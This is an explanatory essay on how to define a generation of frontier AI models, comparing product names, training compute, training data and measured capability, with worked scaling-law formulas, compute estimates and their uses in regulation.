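# Defining a Generation of Frontier AI Models by Compute, Data and Capability

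## What a model generation is, and why product names do not define one

AI developers release their models in series, and people often call the successive models in a series generations. The term matters for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time, because some proposals for governing AI would attach duties to each new generation. It has no agreed definition, but most people have in mind a step about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and GPT-4, released in 2023.

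### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Part of that step came from greater resources. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words in which developers count text. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, data and computing power out of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety. Outside estimates put the computing power used to train GPT-4 at sixty to seventy times GPT-3's.

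The change in abilities is better documented, although OpenAI mostly compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, an intermediate model, rather than GPT-3. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, the score rose from 70.0 to 86.4 percent. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it rose from 48.1 to 67.0 percent. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile of human test-takers and GPT-4 around the 90th. The well-known bar exam result for GPT-4 is probably too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July and at the 45th among qualified attorneys.

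The gains were also uneven. Both models earned 2 out of 5 on a US school exam in English language, and both fell below the 5th percentile in competitive programming. People who compared the models' answers to 5,214 user prompts preferred GPT-4's on 70.2 percent of them, which is a clear majority but too small a one to reliably identify the model from a single answer.

Some of what the public remembers as the jump to GPT-4 had already happened with GPT-3.5. GPT-3 continued a text, and its users had to supply examples of the pattern they wanted. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) identifies GPT-3.5 as the point when users shifted to making plain requests and the model took the role of an assistant. GPT-4 then added images as input.

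### How a large model is made

A large language model is a formula that turns a stretch of text into a probability for every token that might come next. Its parameters start out random, so its probabilities are useless at first. In pre-training, the developer's computers work through an enormous body of text, compare the model's probabilities at each point with the token that actually follows, and adjust the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Researchers call the average error the loss.

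Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, used to train a model. It grows with the number of parameters, because more parameters mean more arithmetic per token, and with the amount of training text, because more text means more tokens. The business-school professor Ethan Mollick, in *Scaling* (2024), gave an estimate of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.

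Post-training comes next. For GPT-4 it included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the model is trained further to give the kind they prefer. In 2023 OpenAI found that this made little difference to exam results, and that on multiple-choice questions the model did equally well on average without it. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credited the company's new model to large investments in reinforcement learning as well as in pre-training.

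A finished model also uses computing power whenever it answers, which is called inference compute. Since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, developers have deliberately used inference compute to get better answers, by having the model write out long chains of intermediate reasoning first. Users can now often set the amount. In *Which Claude model should you build with?*, a guide for users of Anthropic's models, Osmani (2026) warns that raising the effort setting by one level can cost as much as switching to a bigger model, and adds that extra effort cannot supply knowledge or skill the model lacks. Still, because effort can vary, a model has a range of performance rather than a single level.

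Why expect a larger training run to produce a better model at all? The reason is an empirical regularity that researchers call a scaling law. OpenAI used this form of it for GPT-4:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the final loss, C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit to smaller runs. The exponent b is negative, so the first term, the reducible error, shrinks as compute grows; c is the error that no amount of compute removes. If b were −0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove about 11 percent of the reducible error, and the next factor of ten would remove about 11 percent of what remained. Because equal multiples of compute reduce this error by equal proportions, people in the field count compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and it is tempting to define a generation as a certain number of them.

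OpenAI fitted the curve to runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and, soon after GPT-4's training run began, forecast its final loss with high accuracy. It also forecast the success rate on most of the HumanEval tasks, using runs with at most a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. On one test of reasoning, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. So a developer can forecast fairly well how much better its next model will predict text, but much less well what the model will be able to do.

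### What people mean by a generation

Mollick uses "generation" to mean a step in scale, with each generation taking roughly ten times the data and computing power of the one before. His Gen1 covers models with GPT-3.5's capability and less than 10^25 FLOP, Gen2 covers models between 10^25 and 10^26, and Gen3 covers models between 10^26 and 10^27. He presents these as very rough labels. For example, models at 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP fall in different generations although their compute differs by only about a fifth, while two models that differ by a factor of eight can share a generation. If each generation is a tenfold increase, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 spanned nearly two generations.

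Others use the term for a change in kind. Afridi and colleagues argue that later GPT models are not just larger or more accurate text predictors, because they also handle images and sound, use tools and carry out long tasks. The trade publication Techzine took the name GPT-5 as a sign that OpenAI's underlying method had changed since GPT-4o. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* page presents Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, as the company's fifth model generation and emphasizes capability, citing days-long tasks that earlier models could not sustain.

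A model can be a new generation in one of these senses but not in another. A developer can change its method without using much more compute, or use far more compute with the same method, and either change may or may not produce new abilities. Compute, method and ability all changed together between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which is perhaps why that step is such a popular example.

### Why names are no measure

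OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains the naming system the company introduced with GPT-5.6 in June 2026, in which the number identifies the generation and the words Sol, Terra and Luna identify tiers of capability. By that rule, GPT-5.5, from April, and GPT-5.6 were a generation apart. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI billed as "a new generation of intelligence", followed less than ten weeks after GPT-5.6. That makes two generation steps in under five months, whereas the move from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took nearly three years. Techzine denied that GPT-5.6 was a new GPT-4.

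Benchmark results give mixed evidence on whether Astra belongs to a newer generation than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, the two were nearly equal, with 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol. But Astra scored 41.4 percent against Sol's 18.1 on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 100 percent against 78.5 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. These results support arguments both for and against the view that a generation passed between June and September, and the number 6 in Astra's name doesn't settle the question.

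A higher version number does not reliably indicate a stronger model, even within one company. In November 2026, Anthropic's general range consisted of Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Osmani recommends Fable 5.2, which has the lowest number, for the hardest technical work, and it costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5.

Product names also do not correspond one-to-one with models. When GPT-5 appeared in 2025, the name covered a fast model, a slower one for harder reasoning, and a router, which is software that sends each request to one of the two. Afridi and colleagues observe that this blurs the line between the model and the deployed system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are two names for one underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, those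 safeguards passed certain requests, on cybersecurity and biology for example, to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so a Fable 5 user could receive an answer from a model whose name belonged to the previous generation.

Version numbers cannot be compared across companies. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026), by Mike Sexton of the Washington think tank Third Way, listed seven frontier models as of May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 3 and Meta's Muse Spark, which had no number. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in version number does not mean that OpenAI was two generations ahead of Google.

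Requiring sensible numbering would probably not make product names a reliable basis for regulation, because companies choose names to sell products and would also consider any legal duty attached to them. For example, a developer could avoid an obligation on GPT-7 by releasing the model as GPT-6.9.

### A line drawn at GPT-4

One prominent attempt to draw a policy line used a product name. In March 2023, about a week after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter, eventually signed by more than 31,000 people, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, but it did not specify how to measure power. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop.

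One natural way to define a generation is by training compute. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a debate over pausing AI development, gives models with more training compute than GPT-4 as an example of what a successful pause would ban. A great advantage of such a limit is that a developer can apply it before a run starts. But OpenAI had just declined to publish GPT-4's compute, so a rival could only have guessed whether its next run would exceed the limit. Nora Belrose, a participant in the debate, also expected laboratories to exploit the definition, for instance by building models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. The later release of o1-preview gives that worry some support. Mollick judged it likely to be in GPT-4's class by training size, though OpenAI had disclosed nothing, so a compute limit might well not have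 covered it, even though its extra reasoning when answering made it far better in some narrow areas.

If "more powerful" instead meant more capable, the term would have covered o1-preview, but only once it existed, and the signatories wanted to stop the training itself. This reading also doesn't specify what a system must be better at. GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, while GPT-3.5 had scored 36. Taken literally, this reading would also have banned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI described as a cheaper and better GPT-4, though few signatories probably had such a product in mind.

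The pause might have covered no training runs, because most people in the debate thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big run. The name "GPT-4" was precise enough for the letter, which was an appeal and not a statute, since everyone knew roughly what GPT-4 was. A regulator who has to tell a particular company that a particular run is forbidden needs a more precise definition.

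### What a rule would need from a definition

How much more is needed depends on what the rule is for. If a law requires safety tests for each new generation, the developer must know that it has one before release, and preferably before its own staff use the model, but not necessarily before training. Such a law can therefore define a generation by measured ability. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model's cyber abilities could reach the "critical" level in its own safety framework. Since a missed danger usually does more harm than an unnecessary test, the definition should lean toward counting too many steps.

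Defining a generation is much harder for a rule that spaces out training runs. If a developer must wait, or pass a review, before it starts on the next generation, officials have to classify a run that has not happened yet. They can examine little besides the planned compute and data, and forecasts from smaller runs. They also need a baseline. If they compare each run with the developer's own last model, the developer can advance in many small steps, none of which counts as a new generation. If they compare it with the best model from any developer, one that has fallen behind can make a very large advance that doesn't count either.

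A rule that releases old models from oversight applies to models that already exist, so it can use evidence gathered after training. A developer that wants to escape a testing duty will deny that its new model is a new generation, but one that wants its older models freed from supervision will announce new generations as often as it can. If a law had released models two generations behind the newest, GPT-5.5 would have left oversight less than five months after its launch, by OpenAI's own numbering. Such a rule also needs a scale that holds across companies, or each firm's models would count as old after a different length of time. A model does not become less dangerous because a better one exists, so the definition would have to reflect risk as well as rank.

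A definition used to measure the pace of progress needs the least legal precision but the most consistency. Nobody gains an exemption from the result, and researchers can take their time and revise it. But a generation has to represent the same amount of progress over many years, which neither product numbers nor any single test can guarantee.

Sexton argues that legal definitions of the frontier should be dynamic and focused on capability, with training compute as a workable proxy. A capability-based definition works well for testing finished models but poorly for spacing training runs, because the decision about when to start a run comes before the model's capability exists. For any purpose, developers should not be able to change the measure by renaming a model. Test results meet that condition if outsiders can repeat them, and training compute meets it if outsiders can check the count.

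## Training compute as the measure of a step

Anyone who knows the size of a model and of its training data can estimate its training compute with a rule of thumb:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the way pre-training works. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is roughly six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3 this gives:

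6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, the rule's N should include only the active parameters. Interconnects' newsletter article *GPT-4.5* describes GPT-4 as having over a trillion parameters, of which about 200 billion are active. Using the total would overstate its compute at least fivefold. The rule also fits pre-training better than reinforcement learning, which uses many of its operations to generate practice answers.

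OpenAI never published GPT-4's size or data, so outsiders have had to estimate its training compute from the hardware. A run's compute is the number of chips, times the operations each chip can perform per second, times the fraction of that speed the run achieves, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models, estimated from hardware and training time that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). By that estimate, GPT-4 took about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3.

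### Mollick's bands

Mollick's *Scaling* (September 2024) gives each generation a period and a cost as well as a range of compute and a level of capability.

| Label | Period | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of training | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen1 | 2022 | Below 10^25 | $10 million or less | GPT-3.5's level |
| Gen2 | 2023–2024 | 10^25 to 10^26 | $100 million or more | GPT-4's level |
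| Gen3 | 2025?–2026? | 10^26 to 10^27 | $1 billion or more | No model released yet; he expected GPT-5 and Grok 3 |
| Gen4 | "A couple of years" away | No figure | Possibly over $10 billion | No model yet |

Mollick called these labels "not official industry terminology". They are uneven because Gen1 has no lower limit, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 are only one generation apart even though their compute differs by nearly two orders of magnitude.

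The bands fit the leading models of the time. Mollick named five that he thought had roughly similar intelligence: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's compute estimates for them range from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts all five in Gen2. This support is limited because Epoch AI inferred the figures for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro from their benchmark scores, a method that gives models with similar scores similar estimates regardless of how much compute their developers used. The figures for Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B rest on separate evidence.

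Mollick applied the scheme again in February 2025, in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He called Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, the first Gen3 model because it was the first known to have used more than ten times GPT-4's training compute. He also put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Gen3 at first, but corrected the article after Anthropic told him that it was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He thought OpenAI's o3, then unreleased, also seemed to be Gen3. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) lists o3 among the models with less than three times GPT-4's compute, which would make it Gen2.

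So a well-informed observer probably misplaced two of the three new models. The mistakes are understandable, because outsiders can easily see a model's performance but not its compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had benchmark scores similar to Grok 3's, and Mollick found it cleverer for his own purposes, although Grok 3 used more than 13 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimates.

### OpenAI's version numbers as ratios

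OpenAI's numbering suggests a different definition, in which each generation uses a multiple of the previous one's training compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI historically increased training compute about 100 times with each whole version of GPT. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* transcribes parts of a video about how OpenAI trained that model, in which a staff member describes a similar convention of treating "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment".

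The other common reading is that training compute grows tenfold with each half version. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that GPT-4.5 "saw 10X more pretraining compute than GPT4". He was describing a single model, but if every half version brought the same increase, a full version would bring a hundredfold increase, as in the other reading. The two readings differ only in which increase they call a generation.

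It is less clear that OpenAI was counting raw compute. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, Kantrowitz (2025) asked Chen why the new model was not called GPT-5. Chen answered that the company follows its past trends, and described the gains to expect from an order of magnitude of improvement in compute "and in efficiency improvements". If OpenAI counts efficiency towards the order of magnitude, a model's version number could go up by 0.5 with less than a tenfold increase in operations.

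This might explain why estimates for GPT-4.5 disagree. Ten times GPT-4's compute would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and Interconnects reached the same multiple by guessing that GPT-4.5 had five times the parameters and twice the data. Epoch AI lists only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times GPT-4's compute. Alternatively, the lower figure could be wrong. Under Mollick's scheme, GPT-4.5 is Gen3 by the higher estimate and Gen2 by the lower. GPT-5 broke the pattern of rising compute, since it probably used less in training than GPT-4.5.

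### Counting steps with a ratio

A fixed band assigns a generation to a model by itself. A ratio assigns a distance to a pair of models. If one generation step is a k-fold increase in compute, the number of steps between an old model and a new one is:

n = log(C_new / C_old) / log k

The ratio for GPT-3 and GPT-4 is 67, which is 1.8 steps if k = 10 and 0.9 steps if k = 100. The next table applies the formula to four pairs of models, using the GPT-3 figure above and Epoch AI's figures for the others.

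| Pair of models | Ratio of compute | Tenfold steps | Hundredfold steps | Crosses one of Mollick's lines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 67 | 1.8 | 0.9 | Yes |
| GPT-4 and Grok 3 | 22 | 1.3 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | No |
| Qwen-2.5 72B and Inflection-2 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Yes |

The last two rows are real examples of the problem at a band's edge. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute and falls in Gen1, while Inflection-2, from the American start-up Inflection AI, used 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and falls in Gen2 with Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

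Inflection-2.5 is even harder to classify because its developer reported only that it used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. If the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 is right, Inflection-2.5 took 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and belongs to Gen1. Epoch AI reasoned that Inflection-2.5 had probably used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, which it outperformed. It therefore recorded 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model at the edge of Gen2.

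A ratio rule also has a sharp cutoff, since a 9.9-fold increase in compute falls just short of a tenfold step. But under this rule, two models with nearly equal compute can never be a full step apart, which seems like a minimum requirement for a definition. The drawback is that someone must choose which older model to compare against, which brings back the problem of many small steps. If a developer trains three models in a row, each with four times the compute of the one before, none is a tenfold step beyond its predecessor, although the third has 16 times the compute of the first. To prevent this, a rule should compare each new model with the last one that counted as a new generation, not the last one released.

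Bands are easier to apply than ratios because a developer can compare its planned run with 10^26 FLOP without knowing anything about other models. To apply a ratio, it needs the older model's training compute, which may be secret if the model belongs to a competitor. A regulator could combine the two by announcing a threshold of, say, ten times the compute of a reference model and updating it when a new generation begins. Developers could then plan around a number that stays fixed within each generation but keeps up with the technology.

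### How long a step takes

The choice of k also determines how often new generations arrive. If training compute grows g times a year, it grows g^T times in T years. Setting that equal to k and solving for T gives the length of one step in years:

T = ln k / ln g

The latest measured growth rate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a tenfold step takes 1.4 years and a hundredfold step takes 2.9. The 90 percent confidence interval for the rate is a factor of 4 to 6 a year, so a tenfold step could take 1.3 to 1.7 years and a hundredfold step 2.6 to 3.3.

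These results fit the history fairly well. GPT-4 came out a little under three years after GPT-3, with somewhat less than 100 times the compute. Grok 3 came out just under two years after GPT-4, with 22 times its compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, a 22-fold increase takes 1.9 years.

In a study of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI recommended a growth rate for training compute of 4 to 5 times a year and tested it by projecting forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4 times a year would have brought the largest model to 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, and growth of 5 times a year to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4, which was released that month, falls between the two. The test was somewhat generous because the data used to derive the rates included GPT-4. With only the data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have used rates between 3 and 7 times a year, which put the largest model of March 2023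 between about 7 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenfold range.

The rate could also fall. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI found to be lengthening by about 1.4 times a year. It also argues on economic grounds that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, the rate would slow from 5 times a year to about 3.6, and a tenfold step would take 1.8 years. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, and Epoch AI expects the present trends to continue through 2030. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5 times a year since 2024, so the largest runs seem unlikely to keep growing at 5 times a year indefinitely.

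Lawmakers who refer to a generation in a law should therefore not assume that it lasts a fixed number of months. A government that wants a review roughly every 18 months can write that interval into the law directly, but if it ties reviews to each tenfold increase in training compute, the time between them will change.

### Why compute is an attractive measure

A developer can apply a compute limit before a run starts because it must reserve chips and decide roughly how long to run them, and a regulator would need the same figures. Afterwards, a regulator can check the total using either the parameters and tokens or the chips and hours. If a developer reported a low token count to stay below a line, the chip records should show the discrepancy, provided that the rule specifies which runs to include.

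Large amounts of compute are also expensive, which keeps the number of affected companies small. Epoch AI puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million, so no university laboratory will cross such a threshold by accident. But the price of a given amount of compute is falling. According to *Trends in AI*, training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year while compute has grown 5-fold, so a tenfold step in compute has meant roughly a sixfold step in cost. Mollick expected cost and compute to rise together, and his cost estimates already look too high. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts it well inside Gen3, but it cost half his minimum of a billion dollars. A definition in dollars would stop matching a definition in FLOP within a few years.

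Compute is a useful measure of a step because it is related to what models can do. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI called compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities and attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to greater scale. Mollick cites an experiment in which professional translators worked with models of different sizes. They finished their tasks 12.3 percent faster and earned 16.1 percent more per minute for every tenfold increase in the model's training compute. He also points to BloombergGPT, which the financial company Bloomberg trained on its own data with about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4, with about a hundred times the compute and no special training in finance, generally beat it on financial tasks.

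Later evidence is less favorable to compute as a measure. Epoch AI observed in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs grew much faster, but the largest models were not always the best. Under a tenfold rule, most of the leading models of that period would belong to GPT-4's generation, including reasoning models that could do much more than GPT-4. A regulator who counted only training compute would have reported very little progress. This seems to me the most serious objection to using compute as the sole measure, and counting compute more accurately would not remove it.

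### What outsiders can estimate

Most leading developers no longer publish the inputs to the formulas, so public compute figures vary a lot in quality. Epoch AI grades its own estimates as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is high-precision because Meta disclosed the model's parameter count and number of training tokens. The estimate for GPT-4 is low-precision. The one for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which spans the boundary between Gen2 and Gen3.

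Epoch AI used Anthropic's remark about the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate its training compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. That range covers almost all of the Gen2 band, so it is enough to place the model in Gen2 but not to compare it closely with GPT-4. The model could have had half of GPT-4's compute or nearly five times as much.

Where a developer disclosed too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often estimated compute from performance. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating compute to score, using models with known compute. It then read off the compute that matched the undisclosed model's score on each benchmark and used the median. To test the method, Epoch AI hid the true figures for models whose compute it knew and tried to recover them. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Qwen-2.5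 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 7.9 × 10^24, which would have moved the model from Gen1 to Gen2.

Errors of this size matter more when the estimates for both models in a comparison are uncertain. If one estimate is 2.2 times too high and the other 2.2 times too low, a true tenfold step can look like an increase of anywhere from 2 to 48 times. A hundredfold step would still look like an increase of at least 20 times. A larger k therefore makes a rule more robust to bad data, but it also lengthens the wait for each new generation, to almost three years for a hundredfold step at present growth rates.

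The method has also become much less useful. Epoch AI did not apply it to reasoning models such as o1 and o3, because their scores depend partly on inference compute. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models it had estimated this way. Newer training methods reach the same score with less compute, so the estimate would have been too high. The method is also flawed in principle, because a regulator who infers compute from test scores is measuring capability and might as well use the scores directly.

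By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed were above 10^25 FLOP, which is also a legal threshold in the European Union. It listed another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. Even less is publicly known about the very largest runs. In 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. If training compute kept growing 5 times a year, some developer passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025 and began Mollick's Gen4, but outsiders can only extrapolate. The developer has the chip records, and a rule based on compute would have to require it to show them.

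## Training data as a second measure

Training compute already includes the amount of training data, because the number of tokens, D, is one of the two factors in C = 6ND. A regulator who knows a model's compute learns from the token count only how the developer divided that compute between model size and training data. So the value of a data measure depends first on how much this division matters.

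### Compute-optimal training

Until 2022, developers mostly used extra compute to build larger models. An influential study by Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, but both models trained on about 300 billion tokens.

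Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One of their methods was to fit the final loss with a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. With a fixed compute budget, N times D is fixed too, so a developer can shrink one of these terms only by enlarging the other. The total is lowest when:

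αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The two exponents are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, this condition gives the same ratio of tokens to parameters at every budget, in practice about 20. N and D then each grow as the square root of compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles both the parameters and the data.

To check the result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher, which had four times as many parameters.

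The division of compute between parameters and data matters, but not by much on the scale of a generation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses exponents of about 0.35 to recover the 20-to-1 ratio. With those exponents, the formula implies that a model with Gopher's ratio of about one token per parameter needs roughly twice the compute of an optimally divided model to reach the same loss. A model with 200 tokens per parameter needs about 1.6 times the compute. Both factors are smaller than the average 2.2-fold error in Epoch AI's benchmark-based compute estimates. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) goes further and argues that performance depends mostly on total compute, however the developer divides it. Chinchilla's lead over Gopher is evidence against a strict version of that claim, but the claim is a fair approximation for models with less extreme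 ratios.

### What "ten times the data and compute" could mean

Mollick describes a generation as using ten times the data and compute of the last. This description has at least three readings, and the next table shows what each would mean for a model of Chinchilla's size.

| Reading | Data | Parameters | Compute | Next model after Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold compute, divided optimally | 3.2× | 3.2× | 10× | 220 billion parameters, 4.4 trillion tokens |
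| Tenfold data and tenfold parameters | 10× | 10× | 100× | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
| Tenfold data and tenfold compute | 10× | 1× | 10× | 70 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |

The last row is the literal reading, and it describes models that never get larger, which does sometimes happen. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example of Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, where Meta raised training compute without raising the parameter count. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 may have been similar. If outside estimates of GPT-4's compute and its 200 billion active parameters are right, it trained on about 17.5 trillion tokens, 58 times as many as GPT-3, while the number of parameters used for each token barely changed.

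If a law required tenfold growth in both data and compute for each step, developers could easily escape it. A developer that followed the Chinchilla ratio would not complete a step until its compute had grown a hundredfold, and a developer could delay the step further by putting its extra compute into parameters.

Actual growth has been closest to the first reading. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training datasets have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, they grow by a factor of about 3.7 in the 1.4 years that a tenfold increase in compute now takes.

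### Disclosed token counts

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often publish the models' training token counts. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of such models, covers January 2024 to February 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026), two developers' reports on their own models, provide later figures. The compute column below uses the formula 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters.

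| Model | Year | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 |
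| Qwen3 0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 2026 | 23 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 |

Training token counts rose about fiftyfold between GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, but have grown much more slowly since. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released about two years after Llama 3.1, was trained on twice as many tokens. K2-Horizon 375B, from November 2026, was trained on slightly fewer than Llama 3.1.

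The table also shows that token count alone can't define a generation. Llama 4 Scout used the most tokens but about a ninth of Llama 3.1's compute. Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B, which is small enough to run on a phone, used 120 times as many tokens as GPT-3 with less than half the compute.

Most of the leading closed models have no published token count to put in such a table. OpenAI stopped publishing the figure with GPT-4. Google gives token counts for its open Gemma models, including 14 trillion for Gemma 3 27B, but FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*, a summary of Stanford University's annual survey, names Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that increasingly withhold dataset sizes. Developers that release a model's weights do not always disclose the count either. The tracker has none for xAI's Grok-1, Mistral Large 2, Cohere's Command-R+ or AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large.

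*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose and found them most opaque about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The European Union now requires a public summary of training data, but the summary gives the amount only in bands so broad that they would usually hide a threefold increase. *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press) argues that large developers are falling short of even this requirement.

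### What a token count leaves out

Even if every developer published its token count, the first difficulty in comparing them would be that a token is not a fixed unit. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens, while the larger models in the family have about 250,000, and a smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens. The difference was large enough that the developers lengthened one training stage's context window, the amount of text the model processes at once, from 32,000 tokens to 40,000. A developer could therefore change its token count by changing the vocabulary, even if the text stayed the same.

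The token count also doesn't show how much of the text is new. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 32B on up to 6 trillion tokens by going through about 4 trillion distinct tokens one and a half times. The larger number is the right one for calculating compute, because a repeated token takes as much arithmetic as a new one, but the smaller is a closer measure of the information available to the model. All the runs behind the Chinchilla result used less than one full pass through the data, so the 20-to-1 ratio is not direct evidence about repetition.

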